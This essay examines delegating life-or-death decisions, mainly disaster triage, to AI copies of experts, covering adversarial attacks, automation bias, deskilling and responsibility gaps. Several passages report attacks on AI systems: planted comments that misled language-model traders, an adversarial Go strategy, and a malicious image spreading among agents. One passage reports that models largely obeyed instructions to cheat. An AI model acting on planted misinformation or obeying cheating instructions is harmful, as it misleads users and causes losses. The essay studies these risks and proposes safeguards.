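An error rate measures how often a system fails on the cases that happen to come up, but an opponent can choose the cases. If a copy misjudges 2% of situations, an opponent who knows which ones can try to create only those. Human officers have weaknesses too, but an attacker would have to find them one officer at a time. A trick that works on one copy works on all of them, and anyone who steals a phone running the system can test thousands of tricks on it in private.

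In 2023, an amateur Go player won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. He used a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to beat it. KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself rather than by imitating human experts, but its losses show that a system that very rarely errs against ordinary opponents can still have a weakness that someone can exploit repeatedly.

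An opponent can also feed every copy the same false information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models traded a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as more language models took part. The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments each round, all saying that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With these comments, the average pricing error grew as more models took part, reaching five to seven times the baseline when they made up the whole market. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

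The attack was crude, since the comments told the models to trade on the lower value, and Ross and colleagues did not test whether people would have resisted it. They also found that, among seven models, the more capable ones were more alike in the part of their trading that mispricing didn't explain. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with multiple-choice questions, but in the trading study, coming from the same company made no significant difference.

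If copies exchange messages, an attacker may not need to reach each one. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites research in which a single malicious image could spread through a population of up to a million AI agents. Similarly, one copy in an ambulance service might accept a false report that a hospital is full and pass it to the others. The service could correct the weakness in every copy overnight, but an attacker who knows this has a reason to exploit it everywhere on the same day.

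### Coordinating the copies

The best reply to this is that copies can share information and act on a common plan. Human officers can do this too, usually through a control room, but they need time to talk and may disagree. Copies could report every casualty to a central program within seconds and follow its instructions without argument. Waymo used central control during the power cut, when it directed its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in waves.

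Sharing out the hospital beds hardly requires AI. Let *D*ᵢ be the number of casualties at site *i*, *B*ⱼ the free beds at hospital *j*, *c*ᵢⱼ the expected harm to a casualty from the journey between them, and *x*ᵢⱼ the number who make it. The central program then has to minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ = *D*ᵢ and Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *B*ⱼ

The first condition ensures that every casualty has a destination, and the second keeps every hospital within its capacity. For decades, companies have solved similar problems to plan deliveries. The copies would judge only how badly each person is hurt, which is also the part of the officer's work most likely to be a real skill.

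Some choices are harder to write down, such as how many ambulances to hold back in case of another bomb. For these, developers could train the copies together in a simulator and reward them for the number of people who survive across all the sites. To work out which copy should change, they could score each one on how many more people would have lived if it alone had chosen differently. Each copy would also need to know which site it was at, or ten identical copies would all learn to avoid the crowded centre and crowd the next one instead. Because this training is reinforcement learning, the seventh premise, which is about imitators, would offer less reassurance.

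Any such plan depends on communication, which the emergency may cut off. Axios reported that San Francisco's power cut also knocked out mobile networks. An ambulance service would need radio links with their own power supply and would have to test them with every site transmitting at once.

A central program is also a new single point of failure. If it has the wrong bed count for one hospital, it can send patients there from all ten sites, and if it crashes, all ten sites lose their instructions at once. According to Engadget, a system malfunction in Wuhan stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road. A backup program on separate equipment would help with crashes, but not with a wrong bed count sent to both programs.

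The copies therefore need a rule for when they lose contact. In the example, a working central program fills all 400 beds, and random choice fills about 260. If each copy decides as the officer would have alone, they fill 40. But if there was only one bomb, random choice may send casualties further than necessary. A table drawn up in advance could assign each district its own hospital. That would work well if the bombs were in different districts, but if all ten were in the same district, the copies would again send 400 people to 40 beds.

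## How much to hand over, and whether people can catch the errors

Some errors will remain however well engineers train the copies and share out the hospital beds. The fifth premise is that people can notice and correct those errors. Before testing that premise, it makes sense to ask when handing over a decision is rational.

### When delegation is rational

People often delegate to someone whose interests differ from theirs because that person knows more, as when an investor pays an adviser fees the investor would rather keep. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of when to delegate to an AI system. In their theory, the decision depends on how far the system's values differ from those of the person delegating, how accurate its beliefs are, and what options are open to it (its reach).

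In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own she should always open it, for an average of 2. Bob can look into a second box first, which rules out one of the three values. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob's own payoff is 4 higher than hers half the time and 3 lower the other half, so he opens some boxes he should leave and leaves some he should open. Her average falls to 1.92, and she does slightly better alone. (The paper's scores show a wider gap because the total for Bob omits two of his successes, but the verdict is the same.)

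Reach can matter more than values or accuracy. In another example, Bob has the same values and knowledge as Alice but may also be offered two boxes that she can't reach and that never lose. That raises the average from 0.67 to 1.9. For an ambulance service, the extra boxes correspond to sites that no qualified person has reached. Reach can also hurt, since a copy that can redirect ambulances can make worse mistakes than one that only picks a colour.

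#### Every problem or a defined class

Trusting a system with every possible decision is much harder to justify than trusting it with one kind. Suppose the officer and the copy have the same values. Herrmann and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Dorst and colleagues that she should be willing to delegate every problem only if she totally trusts the copy. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*, her own expectation has to satisfy

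E[*X* | the copy's estimate of *X* is at least *t*] ≥ *t*

If *X* is a casualty's chance of survival and the copy puts it at 90% or more, she must then expect at least 90% herself. The same must hold for everything else the copy might estimate, so a single exception breaks the condition. For example, if the copy gives burned children a 90% chance and she knows that only 80% of such children survive, she should keep some decisions about burned children for herself.

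If her values and the copy's may also differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that she should delegate every problem to it only if she agrees with it almost completely. Once she knows what it believes and what it aims at, she must rank every pair of options as it does. If they disagree about even one pair, she should not delegate a choice between those two options.

Suppose an ambulance service values saving a leg at 5% of saving a life, while its AI copy of an expert values it at 10%. A medic can either save one casualty's leg for certain or raise another's chance of survival by 8 percentage points. The copy chooses the leg. By the service's values, that choice loses the equivalent of 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03 of a life. So the service should not trust the copy with every problem.

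Suppose the service delegates only ordinary triage, where one decision in a hundred is of this kind. In the other ninety-nine, the copy is more accurate than the person who would otherwise decide, and saves an extra 0.01 lives each time. Over a hundred decisions, delegating saves 0.99 lives and loses 0.03. Delegating is clearly right, even though the disagreement is as large as before. The disagreement does little harm only because such cases are rare, so somebody has to notice if they become more common.

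An expert can also be safe to delegate to across a defined class of decisions and still have poor beliefs. Suppose a forecaster says 60% when rain is certain and 40% when it is certain to stay dry. Alice, who has no idea about the weather, can let him decide whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. At a price of 0.50, he buys only on wet days, and she gains 0.25 on average. At 0.90, he never buys and misses some sure profits, but she wouldn't have bought either. She doesn't lose by delegating at any price, although she would often disagree with him if she heard his forecast.

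The theory assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, which neither people nor neural networks reliably do. Herrmann and colleagues argue that opaque systems make universal delegation even harder to justify. They also consider delegating only some of the time and comparing the results, but concede that this helps less as the stakes rise. An ambulance service would have to estimate the copy's values and accuracy beforehand, mostly from imperfect tests.

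### Building for the cases people pass on

If people will delegate only some of their cases, the best system for them may not be the one that does best across all cases. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who sees some features of each case and a machine that has data on others. She can't inspect the machine's choice, so she can only sort cases into categories she can tell apart and hand over those where she expects the machine to do better than she would.

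Suppose a copy receives a casualty's vital signs but no information about the injury, while a medic can see the injury but has no instruments. For one set of vital signs, the right urgency score is 8 if the casualty has been crushed and 4 if he has been burned, and the two injuries are equally common. The copy that does best on its own gives a score of 6, for a squared error of 4 every time. If the medic's average squared error is 3 for either injury, she hands over nothing, and this copy is useless to her. A copy that always gives 8 does much worse on its own, with an average squared error of 8. But it is exactly right for crushed casualties, so she hands those over and keeps the burned ones, which cuts the average squared error from 3 to 1.5.

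Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the best teammate and the best standalone system can be arbitrarily large. Finding the best teammate is computationally hard in general, though they give efficient methods for several kinds of problem. A simpler approach is to release a system, see which cases people hand over, retrain it on those cases and repeat. In simulations, this often worked quite well but did not always find the best design.

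This suggests training the triage copy for the casualties that responders will pass to it. But the medic in the model knows how well the machine does in each category, whereas real people judge this badly and hand over more readily to a system that decides as they would. If the medic wrongly hands over the burned casualties too, the specialised copy's error on each of them is 16, far worse than her own.

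### The person who can overrule

The usual safeguard is to give a person the right to reject the system's decisions, but this does not guarantee control. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers still approve the decisions.

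One reason people miss an AI system's errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when their own information should have made them reject it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that clinicians may put too much trust in polished, confident answers that come without an explanation, so keeping a human "in the loop" is not enough.

#### Nurses and wrong predictions

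In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods describe their study, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, of how far a wrong AI prediction can mislead people. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They did this without AI, with an AI estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI notes marking the relevant vital signs, and with both.

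A good reviewer is very concerned about emergency patients and not about the others. Compared with how well they told the two groups apart without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% roughly means that they could no longer tell the groups apart, and a larger fall means that they worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

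The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses found easy without it. A human check ought to help most on these cases, but participants got them wrong once they had seen the misleading prediction. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. Follow-up analyses by Morey, Rayo and Woods suggest that participants could not reliably tell when the algorithm was wrong. The researchers don't think participants were lazy or had left the decision to the AI.

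Nearly all the participants were students, and they were reading old cases, not treating patients. The largest effects also come from the extreme cases. If predictions improved performance by 60% in nine cases out of ten and worsened it by 108% in the tenth, performance would still be about 43% better on average. Morey, Rayo and Woods object to such averages because somebody may die in the tenth case.

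Automation bias makes a second opinion less valuable. Suppose the copy misjudges 5% of casualties, and an officer who hasn't seen its answers misjudges 20%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about only 1% of casualties. If she sees the copy's answer first and accepts 70% of its mistakes, its mistakes on 3.5% of casualties get through. She would catch more if she had to record her own triage colour before seeing the copy's, but that takes as long as doing the triage herself.

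#### Growing used to it

Checking may also decline with use. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 students and others at a Milan university, most of them computer scientists, watched seven short videos and read an answer about each that they believed came from an AI. They then said whether they would reject the AI's help with a similar task, use it but check, or delegate fully. They chose to check in 230 of 392 trials and to delegate fully in 48.

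The odds of choosing a higher level of delegation rose by about 22% with each further task, even after the researchers adjusted for how much participants said they trusted the system. The estimate is imprecise, since the true rise could be from 2% to 45%, and participants only said what they would do. A supervisor who has approved a thousand correct triage bands has had much more time than these participants to get comfortable with the system.

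### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning strikes.

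Maven was not an AI decision-maker trained to imitate experts, so the strike doesn't show whether such systems decide well. According to The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, no available reporting establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said people kept final authority over what to attack. The dispute is about how much control that authority gave them in practice.

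The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation, reports that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017, and that a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

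Officials told Bloomberg anonymously that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven helped shorten much of the work on target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

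Palantir denies that its software was at fault. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes the company as saying it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Palantir has since added a tool that looks for such deficiencies. Gizmodo's earlier *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that officials told *The New York Times* that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error probably was. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November, so the claim of over-reliance depends on anonymous sources.

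These accounts can be reconciled. The bad data came from people. If the officials are right, people also assumed that the software would catch bad data, which its maker says it was never meant to do. In that case, nobody was checking the data, even though a human approver and a sophisticated system were both in place. Removing the software might not have helped. O'Connor recalls that in 1988, with little or no AI, an overwhelmed American warship crew shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

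### Skills that fade

To overrule a system, a supervisor has to know better than it does at least sometimes, and she may lose that knowledge if she stops making the decisions. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious spots on the screen. They looked only at examinations that doctors did without the AI, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

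The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common kind of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that using the AI caused the drop. The patients or the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. The true drop could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points, and three months is too short to show whether the doctors would have recovered. Still, these doctors kept doing every examination themselves, with the AI only pointing things out. A triage officer who leaves the sorting to a copy would get far less practice.

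The loss is greater for people who never learn the skill, such as junior officers who only approve a copy's choices. If 5% of a service's experienced officers retire each year and no one replaces them, 40% will have gone in ten years. The copy keeps working, so people may not notice the loss at first. But treatments and weapons change, and the service will eventually need new expert decisions to train the copy on. By then, its recent records will mostly be decisions made by the copy and approvals by people who learned from it.

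Losing skill is less of a worry for running the scene of a bombing, where officers probably had little skill to lose. The danger is greatest if the service also uses the copy for everyday accidents, where officers learn to judge injuries.

### Supervisors who prefer not to look

Human oversight also depends on the people in charge wanting to find the errors. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how people behave when they can profit from a machine's dishonesty. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report for them.

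About 95% of participants who reported die rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to write a rule for the machine, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". Others chose the machine's training examples from an honest set, one that sometimes exaggerated and one that always reported a six. Only about half picked the honest set. When participants set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. Results were very similar in a first study of 597 people and a second of 801, in which delegating was optional.

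Köbis and colleagues suggest that people find cheating easier when they don't have to spell it out. A hospital chooses training examples when it decides which expert an AI should copy. A manager who would never order staff to put expensive patients last could choose a doctor whose records happen to show that pattern, and think of it as choosing an efficient doctor. The experiment involved only cents and hurt nobody, so it may exaggerate how many people would do this with patients, but a hospital also has much more than 60 cents to gain.

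Delegating to a machine can also remove a person who might refuse. In a further study, participants wrote instructions in plain language. When the instruction was to cheat, about half of the people who received it fully refused, although they were paid to comply, while language models overwhelmingly obeyed. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Explicitly banning cheating at that particular task worked best to reduce the models' cheating, but someone has to foresee the form the cheating will take to write such a ban.

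### Decisions too fast to check

If a decision has to take effect within a second or two, people can't intervene in time whether an expert or an AI copy of an expert makes it, so this is not an objection to using the copy. ARI, an American policy group, says that in the 2003 Iraq war, the operator of a Patriot air-defence battery had less than ten seconds before the battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The army then kept launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. In a second incident, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently not knowing or remembering that they would then fire automatically, and they hit another friendly aircraft.

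ARI wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to intervene before an autonomous weapon kills. It argues that people can't grasp a situation in under about three seconds and gain little from having more than about seven. ARI would exempt defensive systems that can't wait, which more or less concedes that some decisions are too fast for a person to intervene. For those systems, people decide whether to switch them on and under what conditions.

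But while defenders can't choose how long they have to respond to an incoming missile, people sometimes create the hurry themselves. The school in Minab had been walled off for about nine years, and the rush came from an order to attack on a huge scale at once. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that such short review windows make mistakes inevitable. A service should ask who set the deadline before it accepts that nobody has time to check.

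Triage falls between these cases. A casualty can usually wait ten seconds for a check, but one officer can't check everybody. If she supervises ten sites and the copy at each site sorts a casualty every ten seconds, she receives one decision a second. If each check takes her five seconds, she can check only a fifth of them.

### Safeguards that need less attention

Since a tired or overloaded supervisor misses errors, the service needs safeguards that don't depend on a supervisor. The simplest is to limit what the system may decide and enforce that limit in software. Utah's list of permitted medicines is one such limit. For Minab, a rule that blocked any target without recent imagery might have been enough. NDTV cites a *New York Times* report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old images, and software can check dates without recognizing that a target is a school. Such rules stop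 only the dangers that someone anticipated, and people under pressure to use the system more widely will be tempted to relax them.

Systems that decline to decide when they are unsure reduce some of the remaining dangers, as do imitators that ask the expert for help. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift* describes such a guard for robots. According to the paper, the guard reduces the risk without eliminating it, its uncertainty estimates may be less reliable in situations missing from the data used to tune it, and operators may come to rely on it too much. Abstention may therefore work least well in the unfamiliar cases where it is most needed, so the system still needs a hard limit on which decisions it can make.

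Sampling audits can find mistakes that the copy makes confidently on permitted cases, which neither safeguard catches. The service picks finished cases at random, and experts judge them from the recordings before they learn what the copy chose, so that automation bias can't affect them. If the copy misjudges 2% of casualties, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. A random sample will contain few rare dangers, so auditors should add cases of those kinds. An audit comes too late to help the casualties it reviews, but Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

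Audits also give experts some practice, but not under pressure. For that, the service needs drills in which the copy is switched off and officers sort casualties and run the scene themselves. Comparing their scores from year to year would reveal a decline like the one in Poland before an outage did. In other drills, organisers could leave the copy on and plant wrong answers. This would follow the advice of Morey, Rayo and Woods to test people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, does badly and fails. Drills take up working hours every year, and a service that bought the copy to save on staff will find the drills easy to cut.

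Most of these safeguards assume that qualified people are nearby. The police officers in the foyer at Manchester Arena would have had to decide whether to follow the copy's instructions with nobody qualified to ask. Limiting the copy's scope and letting it abstain would still work there. But whenever it declined to answer, the officers would have to sort the casualties themselves, so they would need to have practised with something like the ten-second flowchart.

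## Responsibility when no person decides

The sixth premise is that nothing that matters is lost when no person decides. A copy that learned from bad records, or that sends everybody to the same hospital, causes deaths that might have been avoided, but the premise is not about such results. To test it fairly, it helps to imagine a copy without such faults.

Suppose an AI system trained to imitate the best triage officer gives every casualty exactly the band she would have given. It therefore repeats her mistakes. She works at one site, while at another a police constable ties on whatever colour the phone shows. There, the system gives a man with a small wound in his back a yellow band, which marks him as less urgent. He dies of internal bleeding forty minutes later, and his sister wants to know why he had to wait.

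If the officer had sorted the man, she could tell the sister what she saw and why she thought he could wait. She would probably remember him for years. The constable can only say that the phone showed yellow. The man dies either way, but several philosophers think the difference matters.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper about machines that learn. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, extended it to weapons that choose their own targets. Applied to the sister's case, it goes like this:

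1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The constable did not choose the colour, and the engineers could not have predicted what a trained network would choose for this man. No human being had both knowledge and control.
3. The copy cannot be responsible either. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can punish only what can suffer.
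4. So nobody is responsible for the decision that made the man wait.
5. Respect for the dead and their families requires that somebody be responsible, so it is wrong to use the system.

Matthias stops at the fourth step. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic and wants morality and law to find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow takes the fifth step. He thinks that killing enemies when nobody can answer for their deaths treats them like vermin.

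One of Matthias's examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, is very close to the triage copy. It is intended for rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If an expert checked each diagnosis, she could take responsibility for it. But Matthias points out that nobody would need the program if an expert were available.

The argument is somewhat weaker for a copy than for the machines Matthias had in mind, many of which keep learning while in use. Engineers can stop training the copy before anyone relies on it, and the service knows that the officer would make the same decisions. But nobody could have predicted that the copy would pass over this man. Matthias does not accept statistics as a substitute for such a prediction, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't settle who is responsible for the one that fails.

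The fifth step also loses some force outside war. Sparrow writes about killing, whereas it was a bomb that killed the sister's brother. He accepts that even in war nobody can fairly be blamed for some accidental deaths, but he objects to methods of fighting that make this the normal case.

#### Finding someone to answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects the first step by separating answerability from blame. People are answerable if others can properly ask them to explain and justify what they did. He argues that someone is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. His example, taken from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve punishment, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death has nothing to do with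 him.

By this test, many people are answerable for the man's wait, including the engineers, the testers, the regulator and the manager who bought the system. Kiener thinks the real difficulty is dealing with so many. If each sends the sister on to the next, she may find it as frustrating as having no one responsible. The most powerful may also be the hardest to reach. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

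The service therefore has to decide in advance who will be held responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for whatever the machine does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Her consent partly answers Sparrow's worry that it would be unfair to punish a commander for choices she did not control. But that consent means little if she has no influence over the system.

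Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the person in charge must set out beforehand what the system is for, what it may do, which considerations it must weigh and when it must call a human. She must then review what it did and revise the instructions. After a death, she must show that her instructions and reviews were adequate to her role and to the risk. She does not have to show that she foresaw the particular decision. If a high-risk system cannot support this kind of review, Baum and colleagues think it should not be deployed yet.

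Under such an arrangement, the sister could meet the service's medical director, who would explain why the service used the copy, how it had tested the copy on back wounds and what it will change. That would meet much of Sparrow's demand, provided the director had the power to refuse the system. If she didn't, she would only be there to absorb the blame. Even with that power, she couldn't say "I looked at your brother and thought he could wait", because no person made that judgement.

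#### The officer who was copied

The triage officer was not at the scene, but the phone showed yellow because of her past decisions, so she arguably meets Kiener's condition about causing the harm. It is less clear whether she had a duty to guard against it. Her job obliges her to protect casualties at the scenes she attends. If the service trained the copy on old recordings without asking her, she had no chance to protect anyone else. If she agreed to it, saw the test results and knew she was weak on back wounds, she had a duty to warn people, much as someone who writes a training manual would.

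*Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes allocating responsibility according to how much control people had and how much they expected to benefit personally. By that standard, an officer who earns a fee for every site and can withdraw her consent bears more responsibility than one who gets neither money nor a say. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) mentions a proposal by Goetze to hold people vicariously responsible through their "moral entanglement" with a system. Under that proposal, even an officer whom nobody consulted might be responsible.

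People are not normally answerable for what they would have done, so the officer is not more responsible just because her copy is perfect and she would have made the same mistake. She may feel something like the lorry driver's regret when she watches the recording, and she can tell the sister what would have led her to choose yellow. The service would be unwise to demand much more, because few good officers would agree to be copied if it made them answerable for decisions at a thousand sites.

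### The claim to a human decision

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that something is lost even if an AI system always reaches the same conclusions as human experts, so her argument applies even to a system that imitates them perfectly. She starts from the duties that come with relationships, such as those doctors have to their patients, judges to the defendants in their courtrooms, and citizens to one another. When a decision could end or ruin someone's life, she argues, those duties include recognising that person as a moral equal. This requires someone who understands what the decision means for that particular life and makes it as their own, which Susienka calls bearing its moral weight.

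Susienka then argues that an AI system cannot give a patient recognition, because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. A doctor who only reports the system's conclusion does not give it either. Handing over the decision therefore denies the patient recognition, even if the conclusion is correct. It also degrades the doctor, who gives up part of what makes her a responsible agent. Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and she wants public debate to settle which ones.

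This argument is more persuasive for a judge passing sentence than for triage. An officer who has ten seconds for each casualty and has never met any of them can't give them much recognition. Susienka excludes weapons and self-driving cars from her argument, partly because their decisions are often too urgent for a person to take over, and triage after a bombing is urgent too. One of her supporting points, that AI judges a person by statistics about similar people, looks weak even for slower decisions, because a doctor does the same when telling a patient the odds of surviving an operation.

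Susienka's argument also has to deal with people who have no access to an expert. If the service refuses to use the copy at the constable's site, the casualties there must depend on the constable's guess. It would be strange to let a man die out of respect for his dignity, and his claim to the better decision seems stronger than his claim to a human one. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who expect bias from human judges may prefer it, but she asks those who choose it to be honest about the loss.

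She also warns that using AI to fill a shortage weakens the incentive to hire and train people. The shortage could then become permanent, which is a serious problem for the argument that the copy is justified because experts are missing. The reason they are missing also matters. No service can station an officer wherever a bomb might go off, but one that dismissed half its officers because the copy was cheaper caused its own shortage.

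If the officer is present, a perfect copy of her offers no gain in accuracy. Even a weak claim to a human decision is then reason enough for her to decide, unless using the copy would free her to treat people. The case is harder when the copy is more accurate than the medic at the scene, because the answer depends on how much more accurate it is. Few patients would accept an extra one-in-ten risk of death to have a human decide, though some might accept an extra risk of one in a million.

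Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, share Susienka's concern for the person who gives up the decision. They teach at the US Army's staff college and draw on Aristotle, who held that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it. A commander who routinely defers to a machine may lose that wisdom even if the machine's decisions are better. The philosopher John Danaher, by contrast, thinks letting machines take over some responsibility can be good for people, because the burden is heavy. An officer could hold both views, for example after having to choose which of two children would wait.

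### Reasons and opacity

People can also question an officer. A colleague could ask why she chose yellow, hear that the man was talking and had a steady pulse, and reply that neither rules out internal bleeding. Another argument against the copy is that a decision about someone's life should rest on considerations that justify it, and not just happen to be right. Because imitation learning rewards only matching the officer's choices, the copy may make the same choice without having her reasons for it.

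Susienka cites Purves and colleagues, who hold that machines cannot in principle have the capacities that moral judgement requires. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both their argument and Sparrow's, and argues that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

Whether a perfect copy responds to the officer's reasons depends on what "exactly the same decisions" means. Baum and colleagues define a system as tracking a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. A copy that relies on blankets instead of pallor might match the officer on every casualty it has assessed so far without tracking her reasons. A copy that would match her on every possible casualty would have chosen red if the man had been pale, with or without a blanket, so it tracks her reasons even though it cannot state them. No service can test every possible casualty, so it can never be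 certain that it has a copy of this second kind.

An AI system's inability to explain its decisions may matter less than it seems, because people already accept a great deal of reasoning they can't follow. In *AI and the expert*, the philosopher Amber Ross (2022) gives the example of deciding whether to flee a hurricane on forecasters' advice. A patient would need something like a medical education to understand her doctor's reasoning fully, yet it is reasonable for her to defer. Ross argues that people mainly want transparency as a sign that a system is trustworthy. If they can establish its trustworthiness another way, an opaque system may be acceptable. Some expertise is opaque even to the expert, as when a nurse senses that a baby is ill before she can say what she noticed.

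The comparison with human experts is imperfect because other officers can follow and challenge the officer's reasoning, even if the sister can't. This is part of why the sister can trust the officer. Ross acknowledges that perhaps nobody understands how the most complex AI models get from data to a prediction. A copy built on a language model can write an explanation on request, but the explanation may not describe what produced the choice.

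The service would have to rely on the copy's record and on tests that change one detail at a time. That is probably enough for a triage band, since no casualty has time to appeal. It is much less satisfactory when a hospital refuses someone a transplant, because the patient has time to object and needs to know the reasons to do so.

### What heart patients say

The people whose lives depend on such decisions may not see them as philosophers do. In *Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, Lindinger, Schiermeier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 470 people with serious heart conditions in six European countries, mostly Germany, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. They asked about the decision whether to implant a defibrillator, which shocks the heart if its rhythm becomes dangerous. More than half of the respondents already had one. Current guidelines select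 patients poorly. Only a minority of those who get a defibrillator ever receive a shock they need, and many people who die suddenly did not qualify for the device.

Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Average support for AI as an aid to doctors was between 3.8 and 4.1 in the three main countries. Respondents more strongly supported taking part in the decision themselves, at 4.3 to 4.6. But among the 355 people in the comparison, average support for delegating the decision to AI was only 2.18. For "personalised risk prediction models" it was 3.13, slightly above the midpoint.

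That difference is odd, because some risk models use AI. Lindinger and colleagues suggest the term "AI" may make people think of opacity and loss of control. A hospital could presumably win more support for the same software by calling it a risk model, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on either figure. The scores also seem to combine two statements, that the system should make the decision and that doctors should base their own decision on it.

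The researchers recruited volunteers for the online survey largely through patient groups and similar networks. The respondents were better educated than the general population, and only 53% of those who started the survey finished it. Lindinger and colleagues caution that the answers reflect considered attitudes and may not predict what people would do in a real consultation.

More importantly for delegation, none of the survey's statements described a system that was more accurate than the patient's doctor, or a situation in which no doctor was available. The decision about a defibrillator also depends heavily on the patient's values, such as whether a longer life is worth the fear of shocks. The survey therefore gives Susienka some support for planned care, where patients want both to be involved and to have a doctor involved. But it is poor evidence of what a bleeding man would want if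 the only alternative to the copy were a constable's guess.

### What the arguments rule out

If these arguments are right, no service should delegate critical decisions to an AI system without naming somebody who will be responsible for them. This is fairly easy to do, because the service can appoint that person before it first uses the system and give her the power to suspend it.

The arguments also give strong reasons not to delegate some decisions at all. A judge who sentences a defendant, or a doctor who refuses a patient treatment, usually has time to think and already has duties to that person. If a competent human is available and the copy would decide no better, delegating offers little to make up for the loss of a human decision. Susienka allows that the patient could still waive the claim to a human decision.

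None of this shows that casualties should go without the copy when no qualified person can reach them. It also doesn't settle what to do when a tired medic is present but the copy is clearly more accurate. Susienka gives a reason to prefer the medic but no way to weigh it against additional deaths.

When the copy decides, people can still do some of what Susienka values. The constable can kneel beside the man, ask his name and tell him help is coming. Afterwards, an experienced officer can watch the recording, form her own view of whether yellow was a reasonable choice, and explain it to his sister.

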